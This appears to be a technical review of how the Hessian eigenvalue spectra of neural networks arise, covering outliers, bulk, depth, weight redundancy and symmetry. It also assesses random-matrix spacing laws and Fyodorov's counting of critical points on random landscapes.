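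These results concern G, but the full Hessian also contains R. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Papyan found no outliers in R for the image classifiers VGG and ResNet, and attributed the Hessian's outliers to G and its bulk to R. Granziol later found outliers in R, though smaller than those of G, so the attribution to G is safest for the Hessian's largest outliers.

Papyan's analysis covers only datasets with equally many examples per class. A more basic limit is that it assumes the data have classes, and outliers can also appear without them. In a regression example from Arjevani, a three-layer ReLU network with d inputs and a single output learns the sum of the positive parts of its inputs, and the number of outliers grows in proportion to d.

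### One formula for data and depth

Linear networks, which have no activation functions, allow exact calculation. They multiply the input by L weight matrices. The output is linear in the input but not in the weights, so the loss surface still curves in a complicated way, as it does for the two-weight network f(x) = abx.

Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto (2026), in *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data*, derived the eigenvalues of G for such networks under squared error. The answer depends on the singular values of the weight matrices, the factors by which each matrix stretches its main directions. They assume that the inputs are whitened, meaning rescaled to vary equally in every direction, and that the layers are balanced, so that all of them share the same singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. Apart from a constant for the scale of the inputs, each eigenvalue then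 belongs to a pair of directions i and j, one at the output and one at the input:

λ_ij = σᵢ^(2(L−1)) + σᵢ^(2(L−2)) σⱼ² + … + σⱼ^(2(L−1))

The sum has one term per layer, and each term measures how strongly a change in that layer can alter output i in response to input j.

The data affect sharpness through the singular values, because a trained network has to reproduce the relation between inputs and labels. For classification with unit-variance inputs, Singh and colleagues show that a network that fits its labels perfectly has a sharpness of L·α^(1−1/L), where L is the number of layers and α is the share of examples in the largest class. A two-layer network has a sharpness of about 0.63 with ten equal classes and about 1.41 if half the examples belong to one class.

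They then dropped the assumptions in turn. Without whitened inputs the prediction failed, and sharpness no longer varied consistently with the share of the largest class. With a standard random initialisation in place of balanced layers, sharpness still rose with class imbalance. Adding a tanh activation, which squashes each value into the range from −1 to 1, changed the numbers slightly but kept the trend. The result therefore depends most on whitened inputs, the assumption that real data violate most clearly. The linear theory also implies that sharpness does not depend on dataset size, which conflicts with earlier measurements by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, in which sharpness grew with dataset size.

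Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Data*, also study linear networks, but make the data as even as possible in order to show that uneven data are not necessary for a split spectrum. Their theorem assumes:

- squared error, averaged over the whole data distribution, with whitened inputs;
- hidden layers at least as wide as the smaller of the input and output dimensions;
- a target that passes on r input directions with equal strength and ignores the rest;
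- balanced initial weights, already aligned with the directions of the target;
- a small learning rate, and r singular values that stay close to one another.

Late in training, the eigenvalues that don't approach zero fall into two groups. For a network of depth L with d input directions, d′ outputs and r singular values of typical size m, r² eigenvalues lie near L·m^(2(L−1)) and another (d + d′ − 2r)r lie near m^(2(L−1)). The ratio between the groups is proportional to L. If the singular values start out equal, the ratio is L, up to an error that shrinks exponentially during training.

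The formula of Singh and colleagues shows where the factor comes from. If both directions in a pair are among the r that the network uses, all L layers contribute equally. If only one is, the pair is mixed: the other direction has a singular value of zero, and a single layer contributes. Singh and colleagues bound the number of non-zero eigenvalues by the square of the narrowest layer's width, which is too low because it leaves out the mixed pairs. Once these are included, the two papers describe the same spectrum.

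Deng and colleagues simulated a three-layer network with 10 inputs, 16 outputs, 20 units in each hidden layer and r = 4. Its 920 Hessian eigenvalues included groups of 16 and 72, about a factor of three apart. The ratio between the groups followed the depth L from two to seven layers, and did so again with tanh activations. One condition of the theorem is that the largest of the r singular values may exceed the smallest by a factor of at most L^(1/(2(L−1))). This limit falls from 1.41 at two layers to 1.18 at seven, so the condition becomes stricter with depth, although Deng and colleagues remark that it becomes easier to satisfy.

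The theorem proves that depth alone can split a spectrum, but not that depth causes most of the split in practical networks. Deng and colleagues accept that uneven data contribute too, and even in their setting the task determines the size of the upper group, r². Measurements by Singh and colleagues also suggest that the depth factor is weak on real inputs. In balanced linear networks, sharpness lies between the contribution of the first layer alone and L times that value. They found sharpness near the top of this range with whitened inputs, but near the bottom with the original image datasets.

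### Flat directions from redundant weights

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, trace the bulk to redundancy in the weights. In a two-layer linear network, multiplying the first weight matrix by any invertible matrix and the second by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. In f(x) = abx, for example, doubling a and halving b moves the weights along the valley ab = 1. A linear network with N inputs, N hidden units and C outputs has N² + NC weights. These changes make N² directions flat, so at most NC eigenvalues are non-zero at a perfect fit.

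A ReLU network's only exact symmetries are the rescalings of each of its N hidden units. The linear network's other flat directions acquire a slight curvature. Kühn and Rosenow followed this change in a network with 20 inputs, 20 hidden units, three outputs and 460 weights, using an activation that multiplies negative values by 1 − ε. At ε = 0 the network is linear, and 400 eigenvalues are zero. As ε grew to 1, which gives ordinary ReLU, 20 of these stayed at zero and most of the others rose in proportion to ε². The final spectrum had 63 large eigenvalues, separated by a small gap from the rest.

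Sixty of the 63 are the NC eigenvalues of the linear network. The other three arise because ReLU outputs are positive on average, which gives the gradients a non-zero mean. This is the mechanism Papyan described, so the two accounts are compatible. Gradient means produce the most prominent outliers, and redundancy produces the bulk.

Kühn and Rosenow ran a harder test on a three-layer ReLU network with 410,880 weights, which reached 53% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They whitened the 100 most variable input directions, and a linear copy of the network then predicted 900 directions of high curvature. Apart from nine outliers, the 900 leading eigenvectors of the real Hessian lay almost entirely outside the linear copy's flat directions. The top 5,000 eigenvectors covered about 95% of the 900 predicted directions, so the rest of the bulk could contain little of them. With the original input variances,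 the boundary between high-curvature and flat directions blurred, because input directions that barely vary also produce small eigenvalues.

The loss stays constant however far the weights move along an exact continuous symmetry, so in this unusual case a zero eigenvalue comes with information about distant points. That information comes from the architecture, not the Hessian. Swapping two hidden units also leaves the output unchanged, so it turns one minimum into another that may be far away. This swap is a discrete jump, and Kühn and Rosenow note that it produces no zero eigenvalues.

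### Repeated eigenvalues that split

Arjevani uses symmetry differently, to explain why eigenvalues come in groups of particular sizes. Suppose a k × k matrix stays the same under every relabelling of k classes. Then all its diagonal entries equal some number a, and all the others equal some number b. Its eigenvalues are a + (k − 1)b, which occurs once, and a − b, which is repeated k − 1 times. For k = 10, a = 5 and b = 1, the eigenvalue 14 occurs once and 4 occurs nine times. Making the classes slightly unequal splits the repeated eigenvalue into nine separate ones near 4.

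The Hessian of a real problem rarely has such a symmetry, so Arjevani looks for a nearby problem whose Hessian does. For example, a three-layer ReLU network sorts points into k classes, each a Gaussian cloud around a random centre. Replacing the centres with the nearest set of perpendicular centres of equal length makes the classes interchangeable. In this reference problem, only 2k − 1 eigenvalues stay clearly above zero as k grows (29 out of 1,800 for k = 15). Returning to the original centres splits an eigenvalue of multiplicity k − 1 into k − 1 outliers, which gives the observed link between outliers and classes.

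The relevant symmetries combine a symmetry of the data with a symmetry of the network's derivatives. They differ from the familiar symmetries of swapping or rescaling hidden units, which generally move the trained weights to a different point. In one two-class problem, the classes form clouds of points centred at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so exchanging the two input coordinates leaves the data distribution unchanged. Exchanging the same coordinates in a small change to the first-layer weights then leaves the curvature along that change the same.

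That problem is also the strongest objection to random-matrix explanations. A network with two units in each hidden layer has 18 weights, and at the minima that Arjevani analyses, 12 of the Hessian's eigenvalues are zero. Without the biases of the last layer, the non-zero eigenvalues come in three equal pairs. Restoring these biases splits two of the pairs, and the larger pair becomes two isolated outliers. Random-matrix results typically describe the limit of very large matrices, so they alone do not explain the same pattern in an 18 × 18 matrix. They also assume a distribution of matrices, so they do not explain what determines the spectrum at a particular minimum. Fort and Ganguli's model has the same limitation in how it treats the bulk, although its argument about class means would also apply to a small network.

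Arjevani's exact results hold for simple data distributions and mostly for minima written down explicitly. They cover small versions of a convolutional network, a graph network and a one-head transformer. The closest test on real data is a three-layer network trained on MNIST, whose hidden layers treat the ten digits as roughly interchangeable. The eigenvalues for the last layers formed narrow bands when Arjevani measured distance in weight space in a way that respects this symmetry. With ordinary distance, the bands spread into the usual clusters. This supports the mechanism, but the narrow bands depend on a distance that Arjevani constructed for the purpose.

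### Extending the pattern to an untested network

The accounts of data, depth and redundant weights agree on linear networks, where they describe the same eigenvalues. Class means add outliers on top, and Arjevani's symmetry gives a reason for their number when the classes resemble one another. The claims that do not survive are the exclusive ones, such as a fixed link between outliers and outputs, which the regression example contradicts. The accounts also set different conditions for a network that nobody has measured:

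| Account | Condition on the new network | Expected spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Class means (Papyan) | classification, with gradients that cluster by class | about as many leading outliers as classes |
| Data (Singh and colleagues) | nearly whitened inputs | sharpness that rises with the largest class share |
| Depth (Deng and colleagues) | nearly whitened inputs and balanced layers | two groups, a factor of about L apart |
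| Redundant weights (Kühn and Rosenow) | many more weights than the input-output relation needs | a large bulk, whatever the labels |
| Nearby symmetry (Arjevani) | inputs or classes that are nearly interchangeable | groups whose sizes follow from the symmetry, in regression too |

The bulk is the feature most likely to appear in other networks, because most large networks have redundant weights. But its eigenvalues need not be exactly zero. In one region of Arjevani's regression problem, replacing ReLU with the smooth activation GELU removed a family of exactly flat directions.

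The number of outliers is less certain. If each class mean produces one outlier, a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens should have about 100,000. But some tokens are far more common than others, and Papyan studied only classes of equal size. Meterez and colleagues found a break in the spectrum near their model's vocabulary size, but it disappeared at their largest batch size. Knowing the task and architecture may therefore not be enough to predict the number of outliers.

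None of these accounts derives the power-law exponents measured in the tail. The linear theories with whitened inputs produce a few flat steps instead of a smooth decay. Kühn and Rosenow's blurred boundary makes uneven input variance a plausible source of the decay. If so, networks with the same architecture could have different tails when their training inputs are distributed differently.

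## Do the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues follow one law in every network?

The shape of a Hessian spectrum changes with the architecture, the data and the optimiser, so theorists have no single curve to build on. Physicists faced the same difficulty with heavy atomic nuclei, each of which has its own density of energy levels. In the 1950s Eugene Wigner proposed that the gaps between neighbouring levels, once rescaled, still follow the distribution found in large random matrices. In 2021 Baskerville and colleagues asked whether the gaps between eigenvalues of neural-network Hessians do too, which, as far as they knew, nobody had studied before.

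### Why random eigenvalues repel

The reference model for the gaps is the Gaussian Orthogonal Ensemble (GOE), a distribution over symmetric matrices. The entries on and above the diagonal are independent Gaussians with mean zero, and their variance is v on the diagonal and v/2 above it. With these variances, rotating the coordinate axes does not change the distribution, which is why the ensemble is called "orthogonal".

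The 2 × 2 case already contains the main idea. If the diagonal entries are a and c and the off-diagonal entry is b, the eigenvalues are

(a + c)/2 ± ½ √((a − c)² + 4b²)

and the gap between them is √((a − c)² + (2b)²). This is the length of an arrow in the plane with coordinates a − c and 2b. In the GOE, both coordinates are independent Gaussians with variance 2v. The probability that the arrow has a length near s is proportional to the circumference of a circle of radius s, multiplied by the Gaussian factor e^(−s²/4v). Rescaling so that the average gap is 1 gives

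p(s) = (π/2) s e^(−πs²/4)

This formula is the Wigner surmise. It is zero at s = 0 because the two eigenvalues are equal only if both a = c and b = 0. Physicists call the resulting shortage of small gaps level repulsion.

If eigenvalues are instead scattered independently at random along a line, their rescaled gaps follow the Poisson law, p(s) = e^(−s), and small gaps are the most common.

| Rescaled gap | Wigner surmise | Independent levels |
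|---|---|---|
| below 0.1 | 0.8% | 9.5% |
| between 0.5 and 1.5 | 65% | 38% |
| above 3 | 0.09% | 5% |

The Wigner surmise is exact only for 2 × 2 matrices. For larger matrices it is a close approximation. *Distributions of Consecutive Level Spacings of Gaussian Unitary Ensemble and Their Ratio* (2024) criticises the habit of presenting it as the exact prediction of random matrix theory.

According to *Average weighted ratio of consecutive level spacings for infinite-dimensional orthogonal random matrices* (2025), the gaps between neighbouring eigenvalues of large random matrices have the same statistics under very mild conditions on the eigenvalue density, away from the edge of the spectrum. This holds even if the matrix entries are not Gaussian or the density is not a semicircle.

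But the law does not hold for every matrix. A diagonal matrix with independent entries has Poisson gaps. Baskerville and colleagues list physical systems with Poisson gaps, such as those whose equations of motion can be solved exactly, and others with a mixture of the two laws. A matrix made of separate blocks is another exception, because eigenvalues from different blocks do not repel. Symmetries can create such blocks and can also force eigenvalues to repeat exactly, as in Arjevani's examples.

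Eigenvalues of a neural network's Hessian can also repel one another as the weights change. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) starts from a saddle, duplicates one hidden unit, and gives a share γ of its output weight to one copy and 1 − γ to the other. The network's output is the same for every γ, so varying γ traces a line of saddles. Along this line, Hessian eigenvalues approach one another and then turn away instead of crossing. The exceptions are γ = 0 and γ = 1, where one copy has no effect on the output and several eigenvalues pass through zero together. This result covers one specially constructed line and does not establish how often gaps of each size occur.

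### Removing the density

Unfolding is the usual way to divide out the density of eigenvalues. It replaces each eigenvalue λ with the average number of eigenvalues below λ, so that the average gap is 1 everywhere.

Suppose four neighbouring eigenvalues in the bulk are 1.00, 1.02, 1.05 and 1.06, in a region with about 50 eigenvalues per unit. Four others, further out, are 5, 7, 10 and 11, in a region with 0.5 eigenvalues per unit. The gaps are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 in the bulk and 2, 3 and 1 further out. Multiplying each gap by the local density gives 1, 1.5 and 0.5 in both places.

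The weak point is the eigenvalue density, which researchers know for the GOE but must estimate for measured spectra. Levi and Oz (2023), in *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, describe the procedure as heuristic and somewhat arbitrary. If the estimate is too smooth, variations in density show up as irregular gaps. If it follows individual eigenvalues too closely, it removes the fluctuations the test is meant to measure.

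The ratio of consecutive gaps avoids the problem. In the example, the second gap divided by the first is 1.5 in both regions, and the third divided by the second is 0.33, without any estimate of the density. Atas, Bogomolny and colleagues (2012), in *The distribution of the ratio of consecutive level spacings*, derived the distribution of this ratio r for the GOE from the 3 × 3 case, in the same spirit as Wigner:

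P(r) = (27/8) (r + r²) / (1 + r + r²)^(5/2)

For independent levels, the ratio r of consecutive gaps has the distribution 1/(1 + r)². The GOE formula, derived from 3 × 3 matrices, differed from simulations of matrices of size 1,000 by at most about 5%. A common summary is the average of the smaller of two consecutive gaps divided by the larger. This average is 0.386 for independent levels and 0.531 for large GOE matrices (the 3 × 3 formula gives 0.536).

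### Exact Hessians of small networks

Lanczos estimates are too coarse for either method, so Baskerville and colleagues used networks small enough that they could compute the full Hessian and all its eigenvalues.

| Network | Task | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (no hidden layer) | MNIST digits | 7,850 |
| Perceptron, hidden layers of 10 and 100 units | MNIST digits | 9,960 |
| Perceptron, hidden layers of 10, 100 and 100 units | MNIST digits | 20,060 |
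| Softmax regression on features from a pretrained ResNet-34 | CIFAR-10 images | about 5,100 |
| Reduced LeNet, a small convolutional network | CIFAR-10 images | about 19,200 |
| Perceptron, hidden layers of 100, 100 and 50 units | Bike rental counts | about 16,600 |

A perceptron here is a plain network of fully connected layers. Baskerville and colleagues report 9,860 weights for the smaller MNIST perceptron, but its layer widths give 9,960. The ResNet-34 entry follows the common practice of keeping a large trained network fixed and training only a new final layer, so the Hessian includes only that layer's weights.

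Each network trained for 300 passes through the data with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step. The reduced LeNet reached 69% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best networks at the time reached about 95%, but shrinking LeNet to a third of its usual size had lowered its accuracy by at most two percentage points. The Bike network extends the test beyond image classification with cross-entropy, since it predicts a number from 13 features under squared error.

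For the MNIST and ResNet-feature models, Baskerville and colleagues computed Hessians on batches of 64 examples and on whole datasets, treating training and test data separately. They also repeated the measurements at random initial weights. Unfolding requires many spectra from the same source, so they did it only for the batches. They used a random two thirds of the batch Hessians to estimate the density and measured the gaps in the remaining third. The gap ratios don't require a density estimate, so they could also compute them for a single Hessian over a whole dataset. For the LeNet and the Bike network, they reported the ratios on test batches of 64.

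The histograms followed the GOE curves in every case, although none of the eigenvalue densities looked like a semicircle. Baskerville and colleagues saw no difference between training and test data, between batches and whole datasets, or between trained and untrained networks. They argue that random weights alone do not guarantee the result for untrained networks, because the Hessian also depends on the data. The ratios for the Gauss-Newton matrix G of the Bike network followed the same curve.

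### Zeros and rounding errors

The spectra contained many zeros, and the unfolded gaps did not match the surmise when these were included. Baskerville and colleagues therefore discarded every eigenvalue smaller than 10⁻²⁰ in magnitude. For the perceptron with 20,060 weights, this removed 29% to 40% of the eigenvalues, depending on the batch. They justify the threshold by noting that it is below machine precision, so the discarded values are indistinguishable from zero.

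Many of the remaining values may also be indistinguishable from zero. In standard double-precision arithmetic, a computed eigenvalue can be wrong by about 10⁻¹⁶ times the largest eigenvalue, so an eigenvalue that is exactly zero can come out as 10⁻¹⁷ and remain after the cut.

In the batches where the threshold removed only 29% of the eigenvalues, more than a thousand zero eigenvalues must have stayed in the analysis as rounding errors. Each unit in the first hidden layer has 785 incoming weights, one for each of the 784 pixels and a bias. A batch of 64 images constrains at most 64 directions in the space of those weights, and moving the weights in any of the other 721 changes nothing that the network computes on that batch. With ten such units, at least 7,210 eigenvalues are exactly zero, which is 36% of the total.

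The share of zero eigenvalues is much larger for softmax regression. Its outputs are linear in the weights, so the Hessian equals the Gauss-Newton matrix G, and each example adds at most nine non-zero eigenvalues when there are ten classes. A batch of 64 therefore gives at most 576, out of 7,850 for the MNIST model and about 5,100 for the model on ResNet features. Baskerville and colleagues report that the unfolded gaps of the ResNet-feature model clearly followed the GOE law even without a threshold. Nearly nine tenths of the eigenvalues in that test were zero in exact arithmetic, so most of the gaps in the histogram were between rounding errors. The share of zeros is even larger for the Gauss-Newton matrix of the Bike network, where a batch of 64 gives at most 64 non-zero eigenvalues out of about 16,600.

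Rounding errors spread over a large symmetric matrix resemble random entries, and the eigenvalues they produce may repel each other as GOE eigenvalues do. If so, part of the agreement with GOE spacings comes from the computer's arithmetic and would appear for almost any network.

The ratios computed over whole datasets are better evidence, because thousands of examples constrain far more directions. For the model on ResNet features, the share of eigenvalues that must be zero falls to about a tenth. These ratios also agreed with the GOE curve. Some doubt remains, because nonzero eigenvalues smaller than the rounding error are as unreliable as zeros. Repeating the analysis with a threshold set at the rounding error, or with higher-precision arithmetic, would show how much of the agreement survives.

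Baskerville and colleagues also compared the histograms with the theoretical curves only by eye, and did not report a goodness-of-fit test. A histogram is enough to rule out independent levels, but a small share of them, for instance from parts of the network that barely interact, would be hard to see. A spectrum of 20,000 reliable eigenvalues would determine the average gap ratio to within about 0.002, compared with a difference of 0.145 between the values for independent and GOE levels.

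### A test through the outliers

For larger networks, researchers can measure the outlier eigenvalues but not the gaps. In *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022) worked out how the outliers should move with batch size if the noise in the Hessian behaves like a random matrix.

Their test uses a property of eigenvectors instead of gaps. The GOE has no preferred axes, so each of its eigenvectors points in a uniformly random direction. In a matrix of size N, the squared components of such a vector average 1/N, and none is far larger than the rest. With N = 10,000, a typical component is about 0.01 in size. These eigenvectors are called delocalised, unlike those concentrated on a few weights, such as the weights of a single layer.

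The 2022 model splits the Hessian measured on a batch of b examples into two parts:

H(b) = A + s(b) X

A is the Hessian averaged over the whole data distribution, which has a few outliers θ₁, θ₂ and so on. X is the noise from using a finite batch, and s(b) is a factor that shrinks as the batch grows. The model places few restrictions on X, whose density can have any reasonable shape, including a spike at zero. The main assumption is that its eigenvectors are delocalised, in a precise sense known as quantum unique ergodicity. If s(b) falls like b^(−υ) and the outliers are large, each one should appear at

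λⱼ(b) ≈ θⱼ + α/b^υ + (β/b^(2υ)) (1/θⱼ + γ/θⱼ²)

Here α is the average eigenvalue of the noise, which shifts all the outliers equally, and β is the variance of the noise eigenvalues. The number γ is small if A has few non-zero eigenvalues apart from its outliers. The term β/θⱼ is a form of level repulsion, in which the noisy bulk pushes the outlier upwards. The push weakens as the outlier gets further away.

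For example, if υ = ½, α = γ = 0 and β = 1,000, an outlier with a true value of 10 appears at about 11 on batches of 100 examples and at 10.1 on batches of 1,000. One with a true value of 20 rises by only half as much. Small batches therefore make the loss surface look sharper than it is.

Baskerville and colleagues compared the formula with eigenvalues from VGG16 and WideResNet-28×10, two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, and from a perceptron trained on MNIST. For each batch size, they used the Lanczos method to compute the five largest eigenvalues on ten random batches and averaged the results. They repeated this every 25 epochs (passes through the training data) for the two large networks and every epoch for the perceptron. Each time, they fitted α, β, γ, the five true outliers and the exponent υ, choosing υ from nine values between 0.1 and 0.9.

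| Network | Before training | During training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | excellent | reasonable | good |
| VGG16 | excellent | reasonable until about epoch 225 | almost complete failure |
| Perceptron | excellent | poor after one epoch | poor |

They conjecture that the order reflects how difficult the loss surfaces are. Networks with residual connections, like the WideResNet, are thought to have smoother surfaces, and the perceptron may be too small for high-dimensional effects to appear. They made this guess after seeing the results, and the experiment did not vary smoothness or size separately.

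The good fits are weak evidence for random-matrix behaviour. Nine adjustable numbers describe five curves that all change smoothly with batch size, and other formulas might fit just as well. The fits were also uniformly excellent only before training, when the weights are random. The exponent υ should be ½ if the noise is independent across examples. The paper reports in one passage that ½ fits roughly best, but in another that the best exponent is generally not ½ and seems to change during training.

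The bad fits are hard to interpret because the experiment doesn't isolate their cause. The formula can fail because the eigenvectors of the noise are not delocalised, because the noise doesn't shrink by a simple factor as batches grow, or because A has too many non-zero eigenvalues. MNIST perceptrons are the only type of network covered by both tests. Their gaps agreed with the GOE after training in the 2021 test, but the outlier formula failed after a single epoch in the 2022 test. Either the gap law can hold in trained networks where the formula's other assumptions fail, or one of the tests is unreliable.

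Random matrix theory gives a reason to expect GOE gaps and delocalised eigenvectors to occur together. For many families of random matrices, mathematicians have proved a "local law", which means that even a very narrow window of the spectrum contains close to the number of eigenvalues that the overall density predicts. Local laws are the key step in proofs that gaps follow the GOE and, for one broad family, in the proof that eigenvectors are delocalised. The 2022 paper argues from the observed gaps that a local law is plausible for Hessians, and then assumes delocalisation.

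Each step could fail. The proof of delocalisation relies on an "isotropic" local law, which treats all directions in weight space alike. Baskerville and colleagues think an "anisotropic" law is more plausible for neural networks, because the entries of the Hessian depend on one another, and they know of no proof of delocalisation in that case. In the language model measured by Meterez and colleagues, the eigenvectors of the largest eigenvalues were concentrated mostly in one layer. These are eigenvectors of the Hessian, not of the batch noise, so they do not contradict the assumption, but they are a further reason for caution because they show that layers can matter a great deal.

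### Weight matrices, images and attention

Since 2022, researchers have found the same gap law in other matrices connected with neural networks. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, studied weight matrices, which are far smaller than the Hessian. A layer connecting 4,096 units to 4,096 others has a matrix with 4,096 singular values, whatever the size of the network. The researchers could therefore include large classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19) as well as several small networks trained on CIFAR-10.

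They ran a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions, on 22 layers. The test did not reject the Wigner surmise for any layer at the 5% level. They also fitted the Brody distribution, a family of curves whose parameter is 0 for independent eigenvalues and 1 for the surmise. The fitted values lay between 0.79 and 1.04, with errors of 0.04 to 0.14.

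Thamm and colleagues used random matrix theory as a null hypothesis, so agreement with it means that no structure was detected. They interpret the result as a sign that most of each weight matrix remains as random as it was at initialisation. The singular vectors that departed from randomness belonged mainly to the largest singular values, which is where Thamm and colleagues locate the learned information. They also trained networks in a "lazy" regime, in which the weights barely move, and in a "rich" regime, in which they change a lot. The gaps followed the same law in both, although the singular values and vectors differed. The gap law is therefore a poor detector of learning in weight matrices, and the 2021 results suggest the same is true for Hessians.

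Levi and Oz found GOE gaps in matrices that involve no network: the covariances between pixels in image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. The bulk of the eigenvalues followed random-matrix predictions, and artificial Gaussian data with suitable correlations gave the same result. For softmax regression, the Hessian is built from products of input features, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Its gaps could therefore follow the GOE because the data's covariances do, although nobody has tested this explanation.

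*Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) reports a contrary result for the attention matrices of Llama-3-8B, which record how much each token draws on the others. Their spectra resembled those of random matrices when the model answered correctly and those of independent levels when it made up an answer. The comparison on real questions used a measure of longer-range correlations between eigenvalues. Attention matrices change with every input and are not second derivatives of a loss, so the finding doesn't bear directly on Hessians, but it suggests that matrices from a trained network need not all follow the GOE.

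No published study has repeated the 2021 gap measurements on the Hessian of a large network. Baskerville's doctoral thesis, *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), presents the same experiments on the same small models. The largest network measured directly therefore still has only 20,060 weights, about 8,000 times fewer than the language model whose spectral density Meterez and colleagues estimated. Existing methods could handle somewhat larger networks. The full Hessian of a network with 100,000 weights takes 80 gigabytes in double precision, which fits in the memory of one large server.

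## What does a shared spacing law leave undetermined?

If the Hessian of every neural network has the GOE eigenvalue spacings measured in small networks, researchers can predict the spacing statistics for a new network without measuring them, so they would learn almost nothing about that network by measuring them. Nearly all large symmetric matrices without special structure share this spacing law, so it barely narrows down which matrix, or which loss surface, produced the spacings. The law also does not determine the number of directions in which the surface curves downwards.

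### Equal gaps at a saddle and at a minimum

The gaps between Hessian eigenvalues don't determine whether a critical point is a saddle or a minimum. A critical point w* with Hessian eigenvalues −2, −0.5, 1 and 3 is a saddle of index 2, since two of them are negative. Adding the parabola (3/2)|w − w*|² to the loss keeps the gradient at w* equal to zero and raises each eigenvalue by 3. The eigenvalues become 1, 2.5, 4 and 6, so w* is now a local minimum. The gaps are 1.5, 1.5 and 2 in both cases, so every statistic computed from the gaps is the same.

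Reversing every sign also preserves the gaps, in the opposite order, and turns a minimum into a maximum. Unfolding the spectrum removes even more information. Replacing each eigenvalue λ with e^λ turns the four values into about 0.14, 0.61, 2.7 and 20, all positive. The raw gaps change, but the unfolded gaps stay the same, because the average number of eigenvalues below e^λ in the new spectrum equals the average number below λ in the old one. The same is true of any increasing function. Unfolded gaps therefore carry no information about where a spectrum lies relative to zero or how far it stretches, so they can't determine the index, which depends on the position of zero, or the sharpness, which depends on the largest eigenvalue.

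These changes affect one matrix at a time. Surfaces whose Hessians have GOE eigenvalue gaps at every point might still share some global property. Random functions from physics provide a way to test this, because theorists can calculate both their eigenvalue gaps and their number of critical points.

### A parabola that removes all critical points but one

Fyodorov (2004), in *Complexity of Random Energy Landscapes*, studied the surface

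E(x) = (μ/2)|x|² + V(x)

where x has N components, μ sets the strength of a parabola, and V is a random Gaussian function with mean zero. The values of V at two points x and y have covariance N f(|x − y|²/2N), so they depend on each other only through the distance between the points. According to *Exploring high-dimensional random landscapes* (2025), Fyodorov was the first to turn the counting of critical points on such surfaces into a problem about random matrices. Weight decay, a common addition to neural-network training, adds the same parabola to the loss.

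With one variable, the counting formula counts the places where the slope crosses zero. The expected number in a short interval is the length of the interval, times the probability density of a zero slope, times the average absolute value of the second derivative where the slope is zero. The last factor is needed because a slope that crosses zero quickly is near zero over less of the interval. With N variables, the second derivative is replaced by the determinant of the Hessian.

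In Fyodorov's model, the gradient at x is μx + ∇V(x). The components of ∇V(x) are independent Gaussians with some variance a², so the probability density of a zero gradient at x is (2πa²)^(−N/2) e^(−μ²|x|²/2a²). Its integral over all x is μ^(−N). The Hessian H_V of V has the same distribution everywhere and is independent of the gradient at the same point, which gives

expected number of critical points = μ^(−N) · average of |det(μI + H_V)|

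Without the random part the determinant is μ^N, and the formula returns 1, the bottom of the parabola.

Fyodorov showed that H_V is a GOE matrix H₀ plus a random multiple of the identity, JtI, where J is the square root of f″(0) and t is Gaussian with variance 1/N. The Hessian of the whole surface at any chosen point is therefore H₀ + (μ + Jt)I. The second term shifts all the eigenvalues by the same amount, so the gaps between them are exactly those of H₀ for every μ.

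The number of critical points, by contrast, depends strongly on μ. Let m = μ/J and measure eigenvalues in units of J, so that those of H₀ fill a semicircle from −2 to 2. For large N, the logarithm of |det| is close to N times the average of log|λ| over the semicircle, whose centre is now s = m + t. For s between 0 and 2 this average is s²/4 − ½. A shift of size t has a probability of about e^(−Nt²/2), so its contribution to the expected count grows like e^(NΣ), with

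Σ = −t²/2 + (m + t)²/4 − ½ − ln m

The largest contribution comes from t = m. Large shifts are rare, but they raise the determinant enough to dominate the average. Substituting t = m gives

Σ = ½(m² − 1) − ln m

Σ is positive for m < 1, so the expected number of critical points grows exponentially with N. When m > 1, the centre at t = m is s = 2m, which is outside the range between 0 and 2, so a different formula for the average of log|λ| applies. The largest contribution then comes from t = 1/m, and Σ is zero. The threshold is therefore μ = J = √f″(0). Fyodorov (2013), in *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory*, adds that above the threshold the expected number of critical points tends to one.

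Fyodorov and Williams (2007), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking Condition Exposed by Random Matrix Calculation of Landscape Complexity*, describe an identity that helps explain why only one critical point remains above the threshold. Without the absolute value, the average of det(μI + H_V) is exactly μ^N, whatever the strength of the parabola. In this signed count, critical points of even index contribute +1 and those of odd index contribute −1, and the total is always 1 on a surface that rises in all directions at large distances. Above the threshold, only one minimum remains. Below it, there are also saddles and further minima, whose contributions cancel in the signed count but add up in the actual count.

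The same semicircle appears at every strength of the parabola, in a different position. The table takes J = 1.

| μ | Eigenvalues at an arbitrary point | Eigenvalues at a typical critical point | Expected number of critical points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.5 to 2.5 | −1 to 3 | grows like e^(0.318N) |
| 0.9 | −1.1 to 2.9 | −0.2 to 3.8 | grows like e^(0.010N) |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | 0.17 to 4.17 | 1 |
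| 3 | 1 to 5 | 1.33 to 5.33 | 1 |

Each range is four units wide, so even the average gap between eigenvalues is the same in every row. With N = 10,000, a surface with μ = 0.9 has about 10⁴⁷ critical points on average, and one with μ = 1.5 has just one. At a given point, the two Hessians differ only in how far their eigenvalues are shifted from zero.

The row for μ = 1.5 also shows that the sign of the curvature can mislead about global structure. At an arbitrary point, about 7% of the Hessian's eigenvalues are negative, yet the surface has no saddles. The spectrum at critical points is shifted relative to the spectrum elsewhere.

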